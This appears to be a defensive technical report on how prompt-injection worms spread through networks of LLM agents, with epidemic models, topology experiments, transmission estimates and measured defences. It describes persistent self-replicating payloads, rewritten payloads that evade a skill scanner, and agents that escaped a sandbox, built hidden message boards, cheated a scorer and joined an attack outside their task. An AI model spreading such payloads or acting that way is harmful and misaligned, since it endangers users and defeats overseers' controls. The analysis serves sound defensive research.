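A broadcast channel creates a large number of links at once. If *n* agents read every post on a forum, one infected agent can reach the other *n* − 1 with a single post. Wang and Saxena use this number of readers, the fan-out *k*, to calculate when an outbreak becomes possible. If each reader becomes infected and passes the payload on with probability *p*, then

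$$R = k \cdot p$$

Even when *R* is above 1, an outbreak may die out by chance in the first few rounds. Let *q* be the probability that this happens when one agent is infected at the start. For the outbreak to die out, each of the *k* readers must either escape infection or start a chain that itself dies out. Wang and Saxena therefore take *q* to be the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

$$q = (1 - p + pq)^k$$

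The chance of a lasting outbreak is 1 − *q*. For *p*, they used published success rates for prompt injections against individual models.

| Model and injection success rate | Smallest fan-out with *R* above 1 | Outbreak chance, fan-out 10 | Outbreak chance, fan-out 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 4 | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 97% | over 99% |
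| GPT-5.4 under adaptive attack, 63.3% | 2 | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are probably too high. The success rates measure whether a model follows an injected instruction, but a worm spreads only if the model also passes on a working copy, so Wang and Saxena treat the rates as upper reference points. They also assume that attempts are independent and that each infected agent reaches new readers, which is reasonable only early in an outbreak.

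The second assumption matters a great deal on a small forum. Wang and Saxena say that a forum passes the threshold once it has more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model in their comparison. With 11 agents, the first infected agent infects an average of 10 × 0.107 = 1.07 others. But that leaves about 8.9 clean agents, so the next infected agent infects fewer than one on average. On a forum of 1,000 agents, *R* would start at about 107, and clean agents would run short much later.

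The fan-out should also count the agents that load a post into their context, not all those with accounts. On Moltbook, hundreds of thousands of posts competed for attention, and probably no payload spread. A small internal board could be more dangerous if its software shows every new post to every agent.

### What experiments find about topology

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how topology, the pattern of links in a network, affects a group's resistance to a stubborn minority. Their simulated agents played a naming game, in which pairs try to choose the same word from two options. The researchers extracted the agents' rules for choosing from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so they could simulate up to 100,000 agents without querying a model at every step.

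The attack started with 10,000 agents that had settled on one word and replaced some of them with committed agents that always chose the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that changed the group's choice in at least half of the runs. In the network with the most uneven distribution of links, the median critical mass was 3% when committed agents replaced the hubs (the agents with the most links), 16% when they replaced agents at random, and 35% when they replaced the agents with the fewest links. In a more even network, the figures were 6%, 13% and 15%.

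For most models, an attack also needed fewer randomly placed attackers in a network than in a population where any agent could meet any other. Llama was an exception in one direction of the attack. A defender who tests agents in one large group chat could therefore overestimate how well they will resist once they work in separate teams.

These committed agents persuade by repetition and do not inject instructions. A copied payload may also spread after one contact, while a convention needs many, so the percentages are poor estimates of how many infected agents a worm needs. They do support giving hubs special attention, which fits the reproduction numbers in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of how errors spread between agents. In its adversarial tests without a defence, *R* was 0.86 in a ring of agents and 1.21 in a network where a few agents had most of the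 links.

Liang and colleagues tested prompt injection more directly. They arranged agents in a tree, a chain, a star with one central agent, a ring and a densely linked mesh. The attack entered through an agent that read web pages or files, and its target was an agent that could run commands but had no outside contact. The attack succeeded only if the target carried out the injected instruction. Combining these five layouts with three software frameworks, three models, two kinds of task and two attack aims gave 180 configurations, and they ran each one 50 times.

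Success rates ranged from 40 to 78%. Averaged over all the other conditions, they were 64% in the star, 61% in the tree, 57% in the ring, 54% in the chain and 51% in the mesh. The choice of model mattered more than the topology. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the network's shape from that of the route's length, since the payload had to pass through only the central agent to reach the target in the star, but through five others in the chain.

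In another test, Liang and colleagues let the payload spread in all directions and measured how closely each agent's output matched the original instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score at the target was 0.90 in the chain, the ring and the mesh, but only 0.23 in the tree and 0.22 in the star. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* also found that chains concentrated exposure and heavy branching diluted it. The star and the tree therefore seem to dilute a payload that spreads in all directions, even though they had the highest success rates when the attacker directed it along a chosen route. A defender needs to consider which kind of attack to expect before choosing a topology.

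A central position may also affect only when an agent is infected. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents with more readers were generally infected earlier, largely because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent turns. But among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others were infected by the end. In a system that runs for weeks without anyone clearing the agents' memories, protecting a hub may only delay the spread unless it also cuts the routes to other agents.

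### When the hub moves

A plan based on last week's graph can fail because agents change partners. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes that agents can reshape the network by choosing whom to interact with. Some changes do little harm to a plan. In one control, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled every link before each interaction but kept each agent's number of links the same. Hubs still reached a high level of agreement earlier than other agents, by almost the same margin. That control didn't include the attack, but it suggests that a guard on a hub can remain useful while its partners change.

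The plan fails when a different agent becomes the hub. Suppose five agents take equal turns as coordinator, one day at a time. The coordinator writes to ten workers, each link transmits infection with probability 0.5, and the other four agents write to nobody that day. The software clears all memories overnight. If the seeder can see who is coordinating, the expected spread without protection is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 each day. A guard fixed on one of the five agents protects the coordinator only one day in five. On that day the seeder can infect just one agent, so the average spread falls only to (1 + 4 × 6)/5 = 5.

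If the defender protects the coordinator's role instead, the expected spread is 1 every day, and there is still only one protected agent at a time. To do this, the defender attaches the protection to the permissions that make an agent the coordinator, so that both move together. The previous coordinator should lose those permissions at the same moment, or the system will have two hubs and only one will be protected.

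Memory makes the handover more difficult because a seeder could infect an agent before its turn as coordinator. A filter on incoming messages would not stop a payload already in the agent's memory, so the new coordinator should start with a clean memory, or the defender should also check what it sends. The defender could instead place the check on the mailbox or board that all coordinators use. The defender then doesn't need to know which agent is coordinating, but the protection works only while the agents keep using that channel.

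### Links missing from the designers' map

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how incomplete a map can be. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to isolate them from one another, so the designers' contact graph had no links between them. But the agents all installed software from the same package repository, which its makers had not designed to keep users apart. Agents noticed traces of one another's activity there, and one of them set up a message board where any agent with permission to install packages could post.

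More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours. By 13 July, its roughly 1,200 users had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The network changed as new groups of agents started on 10 and 11 July and many others stopped on the 12th.

Many of the agents in the incident had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. No outside attacker had planted a payload for them to copy, so the incident was not a prompt-injection worm. The investigators found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. The incident is therefore evidence about hidden links, but the number of agents on the board can't be used to estimate how readily a payload infects the agents that read it.

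The coordinating role also moved when the agent that founded the board named a successor, which then sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Guarding only the founder would have left the successor unprotected, while protecting the repository would have covered every agent that used the board.

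To find such links beforehand, a defender can have one agent leave a harmless marker in every service it uses, including caches and package stores, then check whether a supposedly isolated agent can read it. Any service that passes the marker on needs an artifact node in the graph. This test won't find every link, because agents may discover routes that the defender did not think to try. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also communicated through other boards, and even after the incident the researchers' data lacked some of the messages.

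## Estimating how likely a contact is to infect

The contact graph shows where a payload can travel, but the game also requires the probability that it crosses each link. A defender can estimate this probability by measuring each step of transmission separately. A change in the system usually affects only one or two steps, so the defender can keep the other measurements. It takes less work at first to plant a test payload in one agent, count how many of its readers become infected, and use that fraction for every link. However, the fraction would be out of date as soon as the agents exchanged more messages or someone began clearing their memories.

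### The parts of transmission

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sets out one such breakdown. The paper analyses a scenario called Order 66, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns a trusted army against the people it served. In the scenario, many agents carry the same dormant instruction, and a later message activates it. The instruction might arrive inside a model that all the agents use, or it might spread from agent to agent. For the second case, Matsuoka writes the expected number of agents of class *j* that one infected agent of class *i* infects as

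$$B_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}\,\tau_i\,d_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

A class is a group of agents with similar models, software, contacts and permissions. The values in the table are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Where to get it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate, *λ* | Contacts per day from the infected agent to the other class | Message and access logs | 2 |
| Active lifetime, *τ* | Days for which the agent can pass the payload on | Time between memory resets, or time to detection | 5 |
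| Delivery, *d* | Chance that a contact brings the payload to the reader | Checks on what infected test agents write and what filters remove | 0.9 |
| Adoption, *s* | Chance that the reader treats it as an instruction | Tests on clean agents | 0.5 |
| Persistence, *p* | Chance that the payload outlasts the conversation | The same tests, after a restart | 0.4 |

The product is 2 × 5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 new infections. Each probability applies only to contacts that got through the previous step, so the defender should measure persistence among agents that adopted the payload, not among all agents that read it.

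Published rates often cover several steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues found an infection rate of about 50% per meeting in the chains they ran, but they counted an agent as infected only if its saved files carried the payload. Their rate therefore already includes persistence, and multiplying it by *p* would count persistence twice. Other estimates combine a measurement with a guess. *AgentWorm*, for example, gets reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying laboratory success rates by an assumed five contacts.

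The product also assumes that every contact reaches a different agent. Each contact in the example succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, so if all ten go to the same reader, the probability of infection over that link is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.86.

### Spread between classes of agent

A system of 100 agents can have up to 9,900 links, too many to test one by one. If the defender sorts the agents into four classes, only 16 pairs of classes remain. The values of *B* for these pairs form a matrix, with a row for each class that transmits the payload and a column for each class that receives it. Matsuoka gives an example with made-up numbers and two classes, networked and isolated agents. Networked agents can send messages and write to shared storage. Isolated agents can't, but they read some of what the networked agents produce, and some of their own output reaches the networked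 agents.

| Infected agent | Networked agents it infects | Isolated agents it infects |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent in its own class, so neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, but the two together can. One infected networked agent leads to an average of 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 new infections in the first round, 1.26 in the second, and 1.38 in the third. The growth per round settles at a factor of 1.092, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius. This value serves as *R* for a mixed population, and early spread sustains itself on average when it is above 1.

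For two classes that are each below 1 on their own, Matsuoka gives a simple test. With *N* for networked and *S* for isolated agents, the spread sustains itself when

$$B_{NS}\,B_{SN} > (1-B_{NN})(1-B_{SS})$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14. A defender could bring the growth factor below 1 by reducing the flow from isolated to networked agents from 0.55 to less than 0.34, without changing anything inside either class. An average over all the agents would not have shown which flow to reduce.

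The matrix describes only the early part of an outbreak. It assumes that conditions stay roughly constant, that infected agents in a class act independently, and that enough clean agents remain to infect. Matsuoka says that real fleets violate these assumptions because their agents share model backends and have correlated credentials, the number of agents is finite, defenders react, and contacts change. The matrix can therefore help a defender compare two designs, but it can't predict how many agents an outbreak would eventually reach.

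### Measurements from simulated offices and homes

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measures these steps in unusual detail. The researchers built 36 simulated settings. Half were workplaces, such as a customer support team, and half were personal, such as a group of friends planning a social event. Each had 3 to 12 people and one assistant per person. Over 10 to 20 time steps, the people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, some of which they passed on. One file contained a payload at the start. All the assistants in a run used the same model, and the researchers ran every setting twice with each of four models.

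The payload consisted of an attacker's goal and an instruction to carry it forward. The goals ranged from planting a false preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. In the main version of the attack, an infected assistant also sent each document it wrote to a service that the attacker controlled, which returned the document with a fresh copy of the payload. This reduced the damage that paraphrasing did to the payload, but the assistant still had to remember the goal and decide to contact the service. A language model labeled which memories and files carried the payload, and a manual audit found no errors.

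| Model | Assistants with the goal | Assistants with the goal and the instruction | Runs that reached hop 1 | Runs that reached hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 76% |

The researchers separated the probability that a file opened by a clean assistant carries the payload (encounter) from the probability that the assistant then adopts the goal (conversion). Encounter ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 across the models. Conversion was highest with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.00, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 0.94, Kimi-K2.6 at 0.76 and GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.69. Assistants usually adopted the goal once they saw it, so what mainly limited the spread was how often they encountered it.

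A defender should weight the links of the contact graph by conversion, the chance that a clean assistant adopts the goal after reading an infected file, and leave out encounter, the chance that it reads such a file. Encounter depends on how many files already carry the payload, which the game is meant to calculate. The defender also needs to know how often an infected assistant writes the payload into a new file. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the goal in 83 to 86% of the files they wrote while infected, and the other two models did so about half as often. The chance that one new file passes the goal to one clean reader is therefore about 0.85 × 1.00 = 0.85 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 0.42 × 0.69 ≈ 0.29 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of this difference comes from how often the infected assistant copies the goal into new files, so a test that only checks whether clean agents adopt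 a payload would miss it.

The researchers followed 1,473 infected assistants for up to 15 time steps and found no measurable loss of the saved payload. The software never cleared its memory files, so the active lifetime was in effect the rest of the run. A defender whose agents start each day with empty memory would need to measure the active lifetime in their own system.

Many chains of infection stopped only because the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the probability that a chain continues for another hop at 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures describe whole chains, which continue if any one of several readers becomes infected, so they are not the probability that a single contact infects. If an infected assistant has five clean readers and infects each with probability 0.22,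 the chance that at least one becomes infected is 1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71. A defender who used 0.71 for each of the five links would expect 3.6 infections instead of 1.1.

Harmful goals spread less well. When the researchers used only goals that would damage security, such as weakening a firewall or leaking data, the share of runs that reached the fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A defender mainly worried about sabotage should use rates measured with such goals.

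### A few agents cause most of the spread

The researchers also ran each model in three larger settings, with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three infected files at the start. The attack reached 60 to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those running the other models. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. This average, *R*, later fell below 1 as fewer clean assistants remained.

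The number of others each assistant infected varied widely around these averages. Of the 318 assistants that became infected, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. This is partly because assistants infected near the end had no time to infect others, but 43% of those infected by step 30 also infected nobody. The highest early *R*, 2.12 for Kimi-K2.6, is an average over 25 assistants, one of which infected 19 others. Without that one, the average would be about 1.4.

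The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 assistants, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. This supports the game's focus on starting points with many readers. However, infections were not concentrated in this way with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others.

A single file could also lead to most of a run's infections. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 infected 14 assistants over the following 41 steps. Counting the assistants that those 14 went on to infect, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, an assistant read an infected file and never adopted the goal, but three other assistants later read the same file and became infected. Those three and the assistants they went on to infect, directly or indirectly, accounted for 25 of that run's 28 infections. The active lifetime in Matsuoka's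 formula therefore has to cover the files an agent leaves behind.

The study has several limits as a source of probabilities. The users were simulated and passed files on according to a script, but a real colleague might notice a strange paragraph or never open the attachment. In the large settings, the researchers arranged the contacts so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone, which partly explains an early *R* above 1. Every population ran on a single model, whereas an office with assistants from several suppliers would probably run on more than one.

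The main attack also needs outbound network access. The researchers tested a version without the external service on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One infected file fully infected 21% of the assistants, and 30% of runs reached a second hop. Infected assistants left the payload out of 32% of their files at the first hop and about 65% at the second. These results can't be compared exactly with the main attack's because the model differs, and the researchers treat them as a lower bound because they made only a modest effort to improve the payload. For an office that blocks outbound connections, they are still a better starting point than the main attack's figures.

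The 36 smaller settings are also a poor test of whether network position matters, because their sharing networks were random and had few pronounced hubs. In these settings, measures such as the number of contacts per person had almost no correlation with how far the payload spread.

### Why laboratory rates do not transfer

An infection rate is specific to a combination of payload and model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned a separate payload for each of its four models, so its conversion rates don't show what any one payload would do in an office that uses all four. The hosting provider can matter too, since the same payload gave inconsistent results when different providers served DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

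The chance of infection also depends on the software around the model. *QueryIPI* (2025) describes an injection against coding assistants that succeeded 95% of the time on one assistant running GPT-5, but only 26% of the time on average across five assistants and three models. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that success also depends on which agents can message each other. Payloads that had evolved in a team where the first infected agent could message everyone usually failed when they had to pass through an intermediary.

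Attacks that work on resistant models also tend to transfer better than attacks that work on vulnerable ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a large public competition to hijack agents. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models, succeeded on other models at rates of 44 to 81%, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in web agents. Attacks developed on GPT-5 transferred to other models an average of 82.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for attacks developed on DeepSeek-R1. A defender who tests a resistant model only with attacks from experiments on weaker models could measure a success rate of zero and wrongly conclude that the links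 are safe.

Suppliers also replace models. On the competition's collection of successful attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a failure rate of 45% and Gemini 3 Pro had 16%. Some of that improvement may be because the researchers added Gemini 3 Pro afterwards, so the competitors apparently had no chance to tune their attacks to it. Either way, a rate measured before an update is a poor guide to the updated system. The defender should record the model version with every estimate and repeat the tests when the version changes.

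These problems can make the estimate too high or too low. Researchers usually report payloads selected for success, so a careless attacker would do worse. An attacker who tunes a payload to the defender's own agents could do better than anything in the literature. For most links, the estimate should therefore be a range.

### Agents that share a model

The independent cascade assumes that each contact succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is doubtful when agents run on the same model, because a payload that works on one of them will probably work on the others. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often agents fail together in 18,000 ordinary tasks, each passed from one agent to a second. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one did. The association was weaker when the second agent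 ran on a different model, but it made no further difference whether that model came from a different company.

The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and the failures it reports are not infections, so the 90% can't be used as a probability in the game. The paper does suggest that a defender should measure variety by counting models rather than providers, though even that count may overstate the variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

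Shared models are common in practice. Of the 15 trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 use one model family, so a payload tuned to that family would have about the same chance of success at almost every hop. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a successful injection against a shared model as a common shock, which hits every agent at once. The paper also proves that some common risk remains even when every agent runs on a different model, if the agents respond to one another more strongly in some conditions than in others.

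Correlation can change which agent the defender should protect. Suppose agent A starts a chain of messages through four more agents, and agent B writes directly to three readers. Every link transmits infection with probability 0.5. In the table, "shared outcome" means the payload works on all the agents or on none of them, with equal probability.

| Entry point | Expected spread, independent contacts | Expected spread, shared outcome |
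|---|---|---|
| A, at the head of the line | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| B, with three direct readers | 2.50 | 2.50 |

If contacts are independent, the payload reaches the end of the line only when all four contacts infect, which happens about 6% of the time. If the contacts share one outcome, it gets there half the time. A defender who wrongly assumes independence would protect B and leave the seeder an expected spread of 3 from A, when protecting A would have limited it to 2.5. A shared outcome makes infection less likely, however, when there are several routes into one agent. An agent that reads three infected sources has about a 0.88 chance of infection if the contacts are independent, but only 0.5 if they share one outcome.

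A defender can build this into a simulation by randomly deciding whether the payload works on each model and, if it does, whether it spreads across each link. This requires tests that measure the share of payloads that work on a model at all and the infection rate per contact for those that do. If 60% of test payloads work and each of these infects 80% of readers, the average rate is 0.48. But each simulated outbreak would use the same rate on every link between agents with that model, either 0.8 or 0.

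Tests may not provide enough data to estimate both the probability that a link transmits an infection and the correlation between links. *Correlation Robust Influence Maximization* (2020) fixes the probability of each link and treats the correlation as unknown, on the grounds that link probabilities are much easier to estimate. The method is meant for someone who wants to spread influence, so it guards against the correlation that produces the smallest spread. A defender would need to find the correlation that produces the largest spread instead.

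### Choosing a hub when the probabilities are uncertain

Uncertainty about the transmission probabilities can also reverse a decision. Suppose hub 1 writes to four workers, and tests put its transmission probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Hub 2 writes to three workers, and its probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. The defender can fully protect one hub, and the seeder then starts at the other.

| Protected hub | Seeder's entry point | Expected spread at the midpoints | Expected spread in the worst case |
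|---|---|---|---|
| Hub 1 | Hub 2 | 1 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.65 | 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 |
| Hub 2 | Hub 1 | 1 + 4 × 0.45 = 2.80 | 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

The defender should protect hub 1 if the midpoints are right, but hub 2 in the worst case, because so little is known about hub 2. Protecting hub 2 is the cautious choice, and it leads to 0.15 more infections than protecting hub 1 if the midpoints are right and 0.4 fewer if the worst case is. If hub 2's true probability is 0.3, though, protecting it leaves an expected spread of 2.8 from hub 1, while protecting hub 1 would leave only 1.9.

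Besides planning for the worst case, a cautious defender can compare each choice with the best one possible had the true probabilities been known, as He and Kempe do in *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016). They show that the worst ratio between the two always occurs with every probability at one end of its range, so only the endpoints need checking. Protecting hub 1 does worst when hub 2's probability is 0.8 and hub 1's is 0.4. The spread is then 3.4 instead of 2.6, or about 1.3 times the best possible. Protecting hub 2 does worst when hub 2's probability is 0.3 and hub 1's is 0.5. The spread is then 3.0 instead of 1.9, or about 1.6 times the best possible. Hub 1 has the lower worst ratio, so by this standard the defender should protect it after all.

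These answers all depend on the ranges, which may be little more than guesses. Protecting hub 2 is better in the worst case only if the upper limit for its probability is above two thirds, so a defender who guessed 0.6 instead of 0.8 would protect hub 1. A defender who plans for the worst case tends to protect the agents they know least about, and if they give every unfamiliar agent a wide range, they may leave a well-measured and more dangerous one exposed. If every link has a range from 0 to 1, the measurements have no effect. In the worst case every contact infects, so the defender can only compare how many agents each hub can reach.

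Another 2016 paper titled *Robust Influence Maximization* found in experiments that the guarantee of a robust choice weakened rapidly as the ranges widened. Its adaptive sampling worked better than uniform sampling of links. In the example, the defender already knows enough about hub 1 and should test hub 2. If 25 of 50 test contacts infect a worker, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.64. The upper limit is now below two thirds, and protecting hub 1 is the better choice both at the midpoint and in the worst case.

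That interval assumes 50 independent contacts. If the three workers share a model and every test uses the same payload, the 50 results mostly measure that one payload, and the infection rate for a different payload could fall well outside the interval. The defender would learn more by dividing the tests among ten different payloads, including some tuned to the workers' model.

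## What isolating, sandboxing and hardening each change

A defender who has estimated the probability on each link must still decide what protecting an agent means in practice. In the game's basic form, protection removes the agent from the graph. Few real measures do that, and most instead lower one of the five factors in Matsuoka's formula for new infections.

| Action | What it changes in the model | Work lost | How it fails |
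|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Contact rate, because links disappear from the graph | Other agents' output no longer reaches the agent, or its own output no longer reaches them | The payload takes a route missing from the map, or a new link appears |
| Sandbox | Persistence | Notes, settings and unfinished files vanish after each session | The payload leaves in a message or document before the session ends, or the agent escapes |
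| Harden | Adoption | The agent refuses some legitimate requests | A reworded or repeated payload gets through |
| Clean (restore a safe copy of the agent's files) | Active lifetime | Useful memories, and staff time | An infected contact or artifact infects the agent again |
| Limit execution | Damage per infected agent, and none of the five factors | Some tasks fail or wait for approval | The agent still passes the payload on, or the harmful act needs only a permitted tool |

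In the earlier example, the formula gave 1.8 new infections. Halving any one factor brings that to 0.9, which is too low to sustain an outbreak, so the defender might choose whichever factor is easiest to halve. However, sandboxing can reduce persistence to zero, while hardening rarely eliminates adoption. Limits on execution, however strict, leave the figure at 1.8.

### Blocking commands and blocking lasting changes

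*AgentWorm* provides the clearest evidence on these differences. It studies attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active instances. The study combined three routes of infection (a web page, an installable skill or a direct message) with three harmful payloads and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. The researchers infected the first agent themselves, and the agents then acted without human help. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect its peer, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. The paper's first version, which appeared in March 2026 under the name *ClawWorm*, reports different totals.

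A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the payload in its startup configuration, carried out the harmful act after a restart, and then included the payload in its reply to a routine message. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

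The payload also stayed in the configuration through five restarts in all 90 further trials. The researchers followed another 90 chains for up to five hops. The average chain length was 4.8 for skills and 4.1 for web pages, both of which carry the payload as a file, but 3.0 for direct messages, where each agent has to write the payload out again.

They then tested OpenClaw's own security controls on four of the models.

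| Stage | No control | Command execution restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saves the payload | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agent carries out the harmful act | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent passes the payload on | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 |

The restrictions either limited the agent to a few read-only commands or switched off its command tool. Both stopped every harmful act. But an OpenClaw agent edits its configuration with a separate file tool, which the restrictions didn't cover, so agents saved and passed on the payload almost as often as before. A trial counts as a success only if it passes all three stages, so overall success still fell to zero, a figure the researchers call misleading.

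They use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for agents that spread the payload without doing harm. Some agents running Kimi-K2.5 became carriers without any added control. The model saved the payload in 65% of trials, passed it on in 55%, and carried out the harmful act in only 48%. Matsuoka points out that a carrier could do harm later if someone widens its permissions or if the payload uses a tool it is still allowed to use.

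A carrier can also infect an agent more powerful than itself. In the office of sixteen agents, suppose the defender blocks commands for every agent except the payments agent, which needs to run them. If the report agent becomes infected, the payments agent still has a 0.5 chance of catching the payload. If infecting the payments agent counts as a loss of 20 and infecting any other agent counts as 1, the expected loss from the payments agent is 10, and restricting the report agent does not reduce it. Logs of harmful acts would also contain no sign of the infection until the payments agent acted.

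The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary container, whose contents disappear when the session ends. The agent's real configuration never changes, so its next session starts clean. The researchers thought a small number of trials was enough to confirm this because it follows from the design.

However, they tested onward spread only in a fresh conversation, so the zero doesn't cover an agent that passes on the payload while still working on the task that infected it. The office assistant that reads a market analysis and drafts a report does this. Its report has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and the payload could leave with it. Sandboxing also depends on agents being unable to escape. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a filtered test environment, and that nobody detected them for days.

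### Hardening an agent

The easiest way to harden an agent is to give it a written instruction. *AgentWorm* tested three sets of instructions from real OpenClaw users on the same four models.

| Instructions | Overall success | Success through skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| General caution about links and outside commands | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| The above, plus a rule to treat outside content as data | 0.53 | 0.75 |
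| The above, plus a ban on changing configuration files at an outsider's request | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The rise from 0.65 to 0.75 for skills could be chance, since each figure comes from at most 60 trials. The attack's survival under the strictest instructions is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers found that agents often read the rule and the payload in the same configuration file, gave them equal authority, and followed the more specific one. This was usually the payload, which was a list of steps.

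The short warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested worked far better against their action payloads. The two findings are compatible. In their chains, the warning was in place before the payload arrived as a message from another agent, whereas a skill comes through an installation process that the agent already trusts. They also ran their long attempt to defeat the warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which *AgentWorm* did not test. A defender should measure how well a warning works with the model and routes in use rather than rely on either figure.

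Whether a partial reduction is enough to stop an outbreak depends on how many contacts each agent has. If the overall success rate is used as the chance of infection and each agent has five contacts, the strictest instructions lower *R* from 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 to 5 × 0.37 = 1.85, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. With two contacts, *R* falls from 1.3 to 0.74, and the outbreak dies out. Hardening agents and cutting some of their links can therefore stop an outbreak that neither measure would stop alone.

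Agents are also more likely to give in when an attacker can try more than once. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 22% and 40%. If the attempts had been independent, the three-attempt figures would have been 90% and 53%, so agents that refuse once are more likely than average to refuse again. A defender who tests each agent with a single message would still underestimate the probability that an attack succeeds over a link that allows several. Limiting how often one agent can approach another might lower that probability with few drawbacks.

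Defenders can also harden the software around the model. The researchers adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, a separate framework that checks each skill against more than 65 rules before installing it and loads the skill's full text only when a task calls for it. The scanner blocked the original payloads in every attempt, but rewritten versions all passed. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, while the comparable rate on OpenClaw was 91%. The scanner would stop an attacker who reuses a known payload, but Hermes only moderately reduced the success rate when the payload was rewritten. The part of the payload that made it spread was ordinary prose, with no dangerous commands for the scanner to detect.

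### Cutting links

Isolation doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If no content can pass from agent A to agent B, A cannot infect B, however persuasive the payload is. Partial isolation may also help, since some payloads in Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding teams usually failed to get past an intermediary.

Blocking one kind of link may leave another. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, restricting outbound network access would stop the main attack, but a weaker version spread without that access. Links can also appear after the defender has finished cutting them, because deployed systems may create new agents, reroute messages and delegate authority while they work. If an isolated agent can create a helper with ordinary messaging permissions, it can still reach other agents through that helper. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and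 found that many evaluations keep the set of agents and the attacker's position fixed throughout a run.

Isolation varies far more than the other actions in how much work it disrupts. Cutting an unused link disrupts almost nothing, but if the defender cuts off the mail agent, ten agents lose their mail summaries.

### How often to clean

Cleaning limits how long an infected agent can spread the payload. The *AgentWorm* researchers projected its effect on 40,000 agents, assuming that a cleaned agent can catch the payload again. The share infected settles where new infections balance the number cleared:

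$$\frac{I^*}{N} = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1 + k\,a)}$$

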